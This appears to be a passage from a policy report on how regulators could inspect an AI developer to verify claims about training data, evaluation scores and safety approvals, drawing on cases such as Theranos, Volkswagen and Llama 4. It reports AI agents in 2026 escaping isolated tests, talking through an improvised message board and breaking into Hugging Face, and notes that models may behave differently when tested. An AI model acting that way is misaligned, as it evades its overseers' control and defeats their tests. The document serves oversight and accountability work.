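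Meta's model card for Llama 3 said that the training data came from "publicly available sources". Internal documents that the court unsealed in *Kadrey v. Meta* in early 2025 showed that these sources included LibGen, a pirate library. One engineer had written that torrenting (a way of sharing large files) from a company laptop "doesn't feel right". A memo recorded that the AI team had received approval to use LibGen after the question went up to "MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg. The model card's wording was arguably true, since anyone could download the books, but few readers would have guessed that it covered pirated copies.

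Internal documents were just as important in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. They showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Ertan and colleagues point out that the court's June 2025 ruling relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. The judge held that training on the books was lawful but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion.

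Anthropic had also kept books that it decided not to use for training. Finding a hazardous paper on Tolland's servers would therefore not disprove claim (a). Officials would still have to show that the training run included it.

These cases also show how slow lawsuits are. In November 2026, nearly three years after the Times sued OpenAI, publishers with claims over 10.8 million works were still waiting for a decision on whether OpenAI's use of those works was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Inspectors who were in the right office and knew what to search for might find the equivalent of Meta's LibGen memo in their first week.

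Developers have received mixed signals about whether to keep old training data, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World describes them as being in trouble either way. Anthropic got into legal trouble for keeping pirated books, while the magistrate judge in the OpenAI case thought that deleting such books could be evidence of wilful infringement.

Tolland has a similar problem with the texts its filter removed. Somebody could steal this library of hazardous biology if Tolland keeps it, but deleting it would destroy some of the best evidence that the filter worked. Tolland could instead keep a list with the title, source and hash of every document it removed. An inspector could then check that some well-known hazardous papers appear on the list and are missing from the files the training run read.

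## Checking a claim about evaluation results

Tolland's claim (b), that its model scored below a danger threshold on a biology test, involves far less data than claim (a). The evaluation log for a 100-question test might be 50,000 words long, which one person could read in a day. Officials will probably need longer to find out which model produced the log and how many other times Tolland ran the test.

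### Comparing the model card with the log

Suppose the threshold is 60%, and the model card that Tolland published with the model on 22 May 2026 reports a score of 52%. Officials could compare the card with the records they find on site:

| | Model card | Log and other records |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | "Our new model" | A checkpoint from 10 April, which engineers trained for another month before release |
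| Prompts | Not mentioned | An instruction to refuse risky biology questions |
| Tools | "With web search" | Every search failed with an error |
| Attempts | Not mentioned | One per question |
| Effort to draw out the model's ability | "Extensive" | One engineer, one afternoon |
| Other runs | Not mentioned | Four, one of which scored 66% |
| Date of test | Not mentioned | 10 April, six weeks before release |

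There could be an innocent explanation for each of these, but each could also make the model look safer than it is.

The model may have become better at biology in the month of training after the April test. If the log includes the checkpoint's hash, officials can match it to the hashes they took from Tolland's storage. If it includes only a name such as "latest", they have to find out which file had that name on 10 April, because engineers may have given that name to a new checkpoint every night.

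A careful evaluation report states which version of the model it covers and when the evaluators made their observations. METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that assesses AI models, did this for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its summary, published on 9 November 2026, dates the observations to 23 September, nearly seven weeks earlier, and explains that a companion report calls the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early".

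The instruction to refuse could have kept the model's score below the threshold. If the model refused 30 of the 100 questions and Tolland counted each refusal as a wrong answer, the model's 52 right answers came from the other 70 questions. That is 74% of the questions it tried, well above the threshold, and someone who found a way around the refusals might get the model to share what it knows. Officials can calculate the 74% from the log alone, but the refused questions may have been harder than the rest, so the model might have scored lower on them.

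The number of attempts matters because language models often give different answers to the same question. If a model gets a hard question right one time in five, ten attempts will produce at least one right answer 89% of the time. One attempt per question may be a fair test of how much the model would help a novice, but an expert who can recognise the right answer could keep asking until the model gives it.

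Officials can judge whether Tolland tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability by comparing this test with how it ran its others. Developers usually want high scores on the tests they advertise and low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. If Tolland's engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts for a coding test and one afternoon on those for a biology test, the biology score probably understates what the model can do.

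These checks are still needed when an outside tester has reported favourably. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on other information, including scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks. If a developer's figures are wrong, an outside assessment based on them could be wrong too.

Officials should also check when Tolland last changed the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses the change under its own heading.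 But if Tolland had raised its threshold from 50% to 60% the day after the biology test, readers of its model card would want to know.

### Ten runs and one score to publish

A developer can get a reassuring score by luck if it runs a test often enough. If each run has a 10% chance of producing one, the chance that ten independent runs produce at least one is:

**1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65, or 65%**

With 20 runs the chance is 88%.

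A 10% chance is realistic for a model that is clearly over the threshold. Suppose Tolland draws each set of 100 questions at random from a large bank, and the model can answer 65.5% of the bank. The model will score below 60% on about one set in ten, because some sets happen to include more questions it can't answer. But its average over ten sets, or 1,000 questions, would almost certainly be above 60%. If Tolland published only a run below 60%, it would leave out the evidence that the model was over the threshold.

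The formula assumes the runs are independent. If Tolland repeated the same questions with the same settings, the scores would be similar, and ten runs would give it little more chance of a lucky result than one run would. Changing the questions or prompts between runs increases that chance.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, but a developer allowed to publish only the better score would have gained four places without improving the model.

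Officials can find selective reporting most easily if the developer keeps a complete run registry, where the testing software automatically lists every run, including those that crash. If Tolland's registry goes from run 3 to run 5, somebody has probably removed run 4. Officials can then look for it in the records of the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines. Computing bills are less useful here than for training data, because a 100-question test may cost only a few dollars.

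If officials sent a document request for "the results of the biology test", Tolland could leave out the other runs because its lawyers might sincerely regard them as "debugging". Asking for the whole registry would work better, provided officials knew Tolland had one and nobody edited it before sending it.

Medical research shows what a complete list can reveal. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what journals had published. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Journals had not published 22 of the other 36, and had published 11 in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals looked positive, while the agency considered only 51% of all the registered trials positive.

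Engineers have to throw out runs that crash or use the wrong settings, so a discarded run doesn't prove dishonesty. Officials should check whether someone marked the run invalid before or after seeing the score. They should also look for the same fault in the runs that Tolland kept. If Tolland discarded the 66% run because of a wrong setting that also affected the 52% run it published, it would have trouble explaining why it discarded only one of them.

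### Misreported tests and poor tests

Officials can use logs they copy on site to prove that Tolland misreported a test, for example by leaving out run 4 or saying that web search was working when it was not. Finding out whether the test was any good would require a rerun or a new test, which the AI Office could arrange under its power to evaluate models.

A rerun can also mislead, because scores vary by chance. If the model's true score is near 50%, two properly conducted runs with 100 fresh questions each will differ by ten points or more about one time in six. A rerun that produced 62% would therefore be weak evidence that Tolland had invented the 52%. Using the same questions, checkpoint and settings would reduce the variation, and asking 1,000 questions would reduce it further.

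Even a properly run test may be too easy to settle whether a model is dangerous. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks.

### Theranos, 2015

The blood-testing company Theranos said it could run a wide range of accurate tests on a few drops of blood. But it used its own device, the Edison, for only about 12 of the more than 200 tests it offered, and ran the rest on conventional machines.

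An early inspection of Theranos's laboratory missed its Edison blood-testing devices. According to the journalist John Carreyrou in *Bad Blood* (2018), staff showed a state inspector the upstairs room with the conventional machines in December 2013, but not the downstairs room with the Edisons. The inspector found only minor problems.

In September 2015 a former laboratory employee, Erika Cheung, complained to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the main federal regulator of clinical laboratories. Carreyrou writes that two CMS inspectors then arrived unannounced and returned in November to finish. Cheung later testified that staff had deleted "outliers" from quality checks until the device passed.

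A quality check tests a sample for which the laboratory already knows the right answer. The inspectors found that in one month 29% of the checks on the Edisons fell outside the acceptable range. They also found that Theranos had given 81 patients results from a blood-clotting test despite problems with its quality checks. CMS concluded that the failures in haematology put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Business Insider's *A very damning letter* reports that only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had immediate-jeopardy deficiencies.

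Theranos replied that the survey "began months ago" and did not reflect the current state of the laboratory, as Gawker's *U.S. Government Finds Theranos Poses "Immediate Jeopardy" to Patient Health* reported. Tolland could make the same argument about a model it had since replaced. But patients had already relied on the old results, and in 2016 Theranos voided two years of Edison tests. CMS also said, in a letter of 18 March quoted by Dark Daily (2016), that Theranos had not supplied acceptable evidence that it had corrected the problems.

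KQED asked CMS for the full list of deficiencies and learned that it would become "releasable" only after the agency approved the company's correction plan. Until then, patients knew that the laboratory had serious problems but not what they were. An AI regulator that withheld its findings for similar reasons would leave a model's users in the same position.

Outside testing had also raised doubts about Theranos's results. In July 2015, researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York sent 60 healthy adults to Theranos and two large competitors for the same tests. They reported the following year that Theranos had flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as the others. But only the inspectors, who could read the company's quality records, could establish that it had kept reporting results when its own checks were failing.

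### Volkswagen, 2013–2015

Volkswagen's diesel cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to two of them and drove them on ordinary roads. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW they tested the same way mostly stayed within the limit.

Inspectors who compared Volkswagen's certification results with its laboratory records would have found that they matched, because the cars had passed the tests. The engine software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect a laboratory test, and turned on the full pollution controls only then. AI models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, and inspectors cannot settle whether a particular model does from company records alone.

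Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator kept testing, found that the recall had not solved the problem, and refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation from the company. Volkswagen admitted the deception on 3 September 2015, after testing had exposed it and before anyone had searched the company's offices.

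The tests could not show who was responsible. Prosecutors searched Volkswagen's headquarters in Wolfsburg on 8 October 2015, and American investigators also obtained internal documents and questioned staff who cooperated. In a 2014 email, the executive Oliver Schmidt wrote that the company first had to decide whether to be honest, and added, "If we are not honest, everything stays as it is." Schmidt pleaded guilty in the United States and received a seven-year prison sentence. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison.

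Staff called the cheating software the "acoustic function", so a search for the legal term "defeat device" would have missed their messages about it. Shortly before the admission, an in-house lawyer warned employees that an order to preserve documents was coming, and about 40 of them deleted thousands of files. Investigators recovered some of the files, but the deletions are a good reason to search a company's office before it knows that its test results are in doubt.

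### Llama 4 and o3, 2025

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised a high ranking on Chatbot Arena. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that the version that ranked second was a variant optimised for conversation, not the model that people could download. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, added it.

Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. According to The Decoder (2025), the customised model's answers were consistently longer and used more emoticons.

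Outsiders could discover this without entering Meta's offices by comparing the downloadable model with the one on the leaderboard. LMArena also had its own records, which Meta could not edit. The extent of Meta's private testing was harder to establish. Singh and colleagues collected samples of the site's comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified 27 unpublished Meta models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a Meta competitor, but their method did not depend on Meta's cooperation.

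They could count the private models but not see their final scores. An inspector at Meta could have looked for those scores and for any messages about which version to enter. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was criticising the company he was leaving, so the team's own logs would be better evidence.

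Another dispute that month concerned OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI had announced a score of more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems developed by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power for its higher figure, and it had also published a lower figure close to Epoch's. Epoch also used a newer set of problems. Epoch could find the gap from outside OpenAI because it had the test and anyone could use the model.

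### Anthropic's risk reports, 2026

Two disputes at Anthropic became known through a different kind of access, in which the company let METR read unpublished information. Both were about claims that a model was below a threshold for automating research.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and wrote that none of them believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how five of the 16 had first answered differently. Anthropic had disclosed this elsewhere and said follow-up questions showed that the five had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model. But it acknowledged in correspondence with METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR called the published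 statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

The survey was also a poor test. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 49% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. METR could see this problem by reading the questionnaire, without testing the model. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests.

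METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, but it could not read the messages to check. An inspector with a legal right to copy the messages could have read them and questioned the employees separately.

The dispute over the August 2026 risk report was about how much doubt Anthropic had expressed in public. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement matched its best guess. But METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the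 indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models had been low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR relied on internal records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

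An inspector at Tolland should therefore look for any uncertainty that staff discussed internally, as well as the score. If a model scores 52% on only 100 questions drawn from a large bank, its true score could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. If Tolland included this range in an internal draft but wrote only "below the threshold" in the model card, it would have reported the score correctly but left out the possibility that the model's true score was above the threshold.

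## Checking a claim about internal safety decisions

To check claim (c), that Tolland's safety committee approved the release before launch, officials depend on what people wrote at the time and what they remember. They cannot repeat a meeting the way they can rerun a test to check a biology score. Cartel investigators do much the same work when they establish who met, what each person knew and what they agreed, usually from emails and notes that nobody wrote for an investigator.

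The main difference is that cartel members deny having agreed on anything, while Tolland says its committee did agree. If the committee saw only the 52% score and nobody told it about the 66% run, claim (c) would still be true, but the approval could be worth little to a customer relying on it. Officials should therefore find out what the committee had seen as well as when it decided.

### Rebuilding the timeline

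Suppose Tolland's minutes state that the committee met on Tuesday 19 May 2026 and approved the release, three days before the model went on sale. Officials could put the minutes aside at first and list what the other records contain, with every time converted to UTC:

| Time (UTC) | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March, 16:40 | Evaluation log | The biology run that scored 66% ends |
| 18 May, 08:00 | Deployment log | The model starts answering a partner company's customers in a trial |
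| 19 May, 14:00 | Calendar | The committee has a one-hour meeting, which two of its five members decline |
| 19 May, 15:20 | Chat | The chair writes, "Let's pick this up after launch" |
| 22 May, 16:00 | Deployment log | The model becomes available to everyone |
| 3 June, 09:12 | File metadata | The secretary creates the minutes |
| 3 June, 11:30 | Email | The secretary sends the chair a draft in which the committee "discussed" the release |
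| 3 June, 14:05 | Version history | Someone changes "discussed" to "approved" |

Together, the records suggest that the committee put off its decision and that someone added the approval 12 days after launch. But secretaries often write up minutes late, and the chair's message might have been about another agenda item. Officials could ask the chair and the secretary separately who wanted the word changed.

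A file's creation date is weak evidence by itself, because copying a file can reset it and anyone can set back the clock on a laptop. An online document's edit history is harder to fake, because the provider's servers record each edit. If the secretary emailed the minutes, the recipients' mail servers also recorded the time.

Forged documents can also contain things that did not exist on their supposed date. In 2017, investigators looking into the finances of Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, received a trust deed dated February 2006 and typed in Calibri, which Microsoft did not release to the general public until 2007. Minutes dated 19 May that quoted a risk report finished on 1 June would have the same problem.

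Officials who overlook a difference in time zones can conclude that an approval came before a launch when it came after, or the reverse. Suppose a committee member in California emailed an approval at 17:45 on 21 May, and the deployment log, which is in UTC, puts the launch at 00:30 on 22 May. California is seven hours behind UTC in May, so the member sent the email 15 minutes after the launch, although the unconverted times make it look almost seven hours early.

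Access records can help show what the committee knew. If the minutes record that it "reviewed all biology results", but only one member opened the results file before the meeting, officials should ask what the others reviewed. If they reviewed a slide, officials need to check whether it included the 66% run.

### What witnesses said about OpenAI's safety board

OpenAI has had a committee much like Tolland's, called the deployment safety board, which reviews new models before release. Several people who had dealt with the board gave evidence in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought in 2024. Musk accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

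Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. AI Directory adds that she made sure the model went through the board anyway.

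An inspector who checked only whether the board had reviewed that model would therefore have found nothing wrong. The attempt to skip the review would have appeared only in messages or conversations between three people. Even with those messages, the inspector would have had to consider whether Altman had misled Murati or misunderstood Kwon.

Another witness, former employee Rosie Campbell, testified that Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it, according to CryptoRank. Campbell said the model itself posed no major risk, but that she wanted safety processes that people follow reliably.

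Microsoft first told the New York Times, in June 2024, that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. After looking into it further, the company acknowledged that the tests had used an early version of the model without the board's prior review. Its first answer may have been an honest mistake, since the test was small and the spokesman had to rely on what colleagues told him. Microsoft's deployment logs could have shown whether the tests used GPT-4. At Tolland, officials would likewise have to ask whether the partner's trial on 18 May counted as a launch.

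OpenAI's directors once checked a claim similar to Tolland's. The journalist Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that in the winter of 2022 Altman told them the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Her request was enough because she knew which approvals to ask for and nobody had falsified the records. But officials who wrote to Tolland asking for its committee's approval would receive minutes with the word "approved" in them.

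The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the directors had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety. But *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian release among the red flags that led to the dismissal. The two accounts may be compatible, since the directors could have thought the model was harmless and still distrusted an executive who did not tell them about a skipped review. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, so outsiders cannot tell how WilmerHale dealt with the Indian release.

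Former directors also testified under oath against Altman's honesty, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports. They had fallen out with him and were recalling events from years earlier. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the case was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle whose account of the safety board was right.

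The exhibits included private diary entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In a 2017 entry about whether to profess commitment to the nonprofit, he wrote that if the company changed its structure three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI said Musk's side had quoted the diary out of context. A diary can show what one person was thinking on a particular day, which minutes rarely do, but officials should read the pages around a damaging sentence before relying on it.

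### Who knew about the escaping agents

The incidents of summer 2026 raised the same question about who knew what and when. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. It described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said that its own security team had discovered the activity. It called these findings preliminary.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, revealed that some staff had seen warning signs long before. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating through an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

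The agents' activity then brought down an internal system on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The leaders who handled the incident did not know about the message board. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that testing resumed on 7 July, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how long OpenAI took to connect the attack to the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July the staff found evidence that the agents were responsible.

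The July statement was right that OpenAI's security team had found the activity, although Hugging Face had found it first. The phrase "highly isolated" is harder to defend, given what the internal team had seen in May. Whether OpenAI knowingly misled the public depends on whether the people who drafted or approved the statement had heard about those observations, and neither account includes that information. An inspector would look for the internal team's messages to its managers and earlier drafts of the July statement.

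The outside researchers OpenAI invited could not do this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, were studying how the agents had behaved, and OpenAI set the period they could examine. Forlini gives it as 7 to 13 July, while Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, give it as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, it left out the observations in May and the writing of the July statement. Jackson and Ford add that three researchers had six days for the work and received much of the data only near the end.

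Some of the evidence was in places where nobody at the company had looked. Agents had also attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. OpenAI staff realised that their agents were responsible only after an outside group had found the activity, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), which carries the Reuters article, also reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that agents had probed Hugging Face as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that its August report had covered that day's event, but the researchers thought the activity went further than the report described.

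Anthropic checked its logs only after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April (Willison, 2026). Before that review, an honest answer from Anthropic to an authority would have omitted these incidents, as with OpenAI's breakout on the German wiki.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the test environment had been connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. An authority could check this unusually well, because the partner, Irregular, should have its own copy of the emails in which the two companies agreed on the setup.

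### What it means to find nothing

Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that Tolland's managers hid the 66% run from the safety committee. They search the managers' mail and find no sign of it. How far this should reassure them depends on how likely concealment was to leave a trace:

**remaining suspicion = P × (1 − T) ÷ [P × (1 − T) + (1 − P)]**

P is the probability, before the search, that the company is concealing something, and T is the probability that concealment would leave a trace that officials would find. The formula assumes that an innocent company's mail never contains anything that looks like evidence of concealment.

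If T is 60%, the suspicion falls from 30% to about 15%. Of 100 companies in Tolland's position, 30 would be hiding something. The search would expose 18 of them and find nothing in the mail of the other 82 companies. Of those 82, 12 would still be hiding something, which is about 15%.

If the managers used disappearing messages, T might be only 30%. The search would then expose nine of the 30 guilty companies, leaving 21 among the remaining 91, and the suspicion would fall only to about 23%. To reduce the suspicion to 5%, officials would need about an 88% chance of finding a trace, which they are unlikely to have if they search only mail. Searching chats, drafts and phones too would raise T, but by less than it might seem, because a careful manager would probably avoid all of them.

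Nobody can measure T precisely, but officials can estimate it roughly by checking how Tolland's managers discussed other awkward subjects. If the managers often argued frankly in their mail about a failed product and a bad hire, finding no mention of the biology run is more reassuring than it would be if they never put anything sensitive in writing.

Silence can count much more heavily against claim (c), because a real approval normally leaves traces of its own. Members receive an agenda, ask questions and tell the engineers to go ahead. Suppose officials begin with a 30% suspicion that the committee never approved the release, and that 90% of real approvals leave some trace outside the minutes. If they find none, the suspicion rises to 81%:

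**0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81**

This assumes that nobody has forged such traces. If disappearing messages meant that only half of real approvals left a trace, the suspicion would rise to just 46%, so an honest company that deletes its chats makes it harder to prove that its committee did its job.

Messages meant to disappear sometimes survive. Ilya Sutskever testified that in 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he sent the independent directors a long memo criticising Altman. He said he used disappearing email because he feared a leak. Lawyers in the Musk case were still able to question him about the memo's text.

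### Records that passed through lawyers

Legal professional privilege protects less in the EU than in the United States. In February 2003, during an inspection in Britain of the chemicals group Akzo Nobel, the Commission copied two emails between a general manager and an in-house lawyer, who belonged to the Dutch bar and had professional duties of independence. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice held that privilege did not cover the emails, because a lawyer who depends on the company for a salary cannot be as independent of it as an outside lawyer.

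EU legal privilege covers advice from independent lawyers that relates to the company's rights of defence, and formally only if the lawyer is qualified in the European Economic Area. If the AI Office's inspections followed the same rule, officials could read an email in which Tolland's in-house lawyer suggested leaving out the 66% run, but not the same suggestion from an outside law firm in Brussels if it was part of advice relating to Tolland's rights of defence.

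American attorney-client privilege covers communications with both in-house and outside lawyers. The leading case is *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), in which a drug company's general counsel had sent managers a questionnaire about suspicious payments to foreign officials. The Supreme Court held that the tax authorities could not demand the answers.

A developer could try to exploit this by having lawyers run its safety reviews. If Tolland's general counsel commissioned the risk report and chaired the committee, the company might claim that everything the committee read or wrote was legal advice. A developer might also copy lawyers on ordinary email. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Google of teaching employees to add a lawyer to sensitive business messages so that the messages would look privileged. Google denied wrongdoing, and the judge declined to punish it.

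Courts do not accept every such claim. After a hacker stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report on the breach from a security firm. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have needed a similar one even without a lawsuit. A developer that has publicly promised to review every model before release would have trouble arguing that its reviews exist only to get legal advice.

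Privilege also protects communications, not the facts in them, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Upjohn*. Tolland could withhold from American investigators its email to a lawyer about the 66% run, but it would still have to say whether the run took place. The evaluation log does not become privileged because someone attached it to that email, and neither do the calendar, the deployment log or the list of people who opened the results file. Officials could rebuild most of the timeline from these records.

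Officials would have more trouble finding out why Tolland acted as it did. If the chair changed "discussed" to "approved" after a call with an outside lawyer, the version history would show the change, but they might never learn what the lawyer had advised. The authors suing OpenAI ran into the same problem when they asked why the company had deleted its pirated books.

Arguments over privilege can also slow a visit. When the Commission and a company disagree about whether a document is privileged, inspectors can put a copy in a sealed envelope and leave it unread until the dispute is settled. This works for a few letters, but if a lawyer was copied into 40,000 chat messages, Tolland and the officials would need to agree on a way to sort them, such as a first check by officials who are not on the case.

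### Whether inspections discourage honest warnings

A researcher who expects officials to copy her messages may decide not to write "I think this model is dangerous". She might phone a colleague instead, or say nothing. When cartel members stop writing things down, the public loses only evidence, but at an AI developer it could also lose a warning that might have led the committee to delay a release.

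The best evidence that fear of punishment affects what people report comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year, NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA normally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. The scheme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

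Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their errors confidentially and without punishment. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic control company, wrote that the company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, which must explain part of the increase. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three controllers after a 1998 near-collision at Amsterdam's airport. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker writes that the number of incident reports then fell by half.

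Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation in 2001. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new legal claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but openness did not lead to a surge in lawsuits.

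None of these studies measured how surprise inspections affect what colleagues write to each other. Controllers and pilots were also reporting their own mistakes, whereas a researcher who warns about a model is usually criticising somebody else's decision. She may want a written record, because it protects her if the model later causes harm.

Inspections would also add only a little to the risk developers' staff already face of having outsiders read their messages. Lawyers read messages from Murati and her colleagues aloud in court, with no inspections involved. The larger danger is probably that company lawyers would respond to inspections by telling everyone to write less. Lawmakers could limit this by requiring developers to keep certain records, such as the committee's reasons for each release and any objections from staff. Developers would then find it harder to explain a missing objection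 than one the committee had answered.

They could also copy the part of the aviation model that forbids employers and authorities from punishing an employee for a warning given in good faith. Extending that protection to the company would go too far. If a researcher told the committee on 19 May that the 66% run was real, her message would be the best evidence that the committee knew, and officials would need to be able to use it against Tolland.

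## Combining inspections with preservation orders, resident evaluators and whistleblowers

If Tolland's safety committee ignored a researcher's warning about the 66% run, she could take it to a regulator. Her tip would give officials the grounds they need to carry out an inspection. They would still have to confirm it with other tools, and using some of those too early would alert Tolland.

### From a tip to a rerun

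Suppose again that lawmakers have extended Article 75a to models, and that the researcher tells the AI Office about the missing run. Officials could proceed in this order:

1. They record the tip and ask her where the test logs are, who can delete them and when they are due for automatic deletion. They compare her account with what Tolland has published, without contacting Tolland or its partners.
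2. They arrive at Tolland's office and hand over the inspection decision and a preservation order together. At the same moment, colleagues send the order to the head office in California and write to the cloud company and any outside testers.
3. They copy the run registry, logs and messages, and question staff separately.
4. They send Tolland a document request for whatever no single employee could tell them, such as a list of biology tests by every team, and check the reply against their copies.
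5. Experts rerun the test on the checkpoint whose hash officials recorded, then try a harder one.

If a preservation order arrived a week before the visit, Tolland would learn which records mattered. At Volkswagen, a hint that such an order was coming led employees to delete thousands of files. But if the company already expects an investigation, officials should send the order at once. When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it would have learned nothing new from an order to keep every related log.

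The hardest case is a log scheduled for automatic deletion on Friday when officials cannot visit until the following week. They could order every large developer to keep its test logs for a month, so that Tolland would not know it was the target. The other developers could reasonably complain about the burden, so the order would have to be short and narrow.

Officials should have time to follow all five steps. Rijo reports that under draft rules of October 2026 for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, each of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, with a maximum of ten years.

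### Orders to keep data

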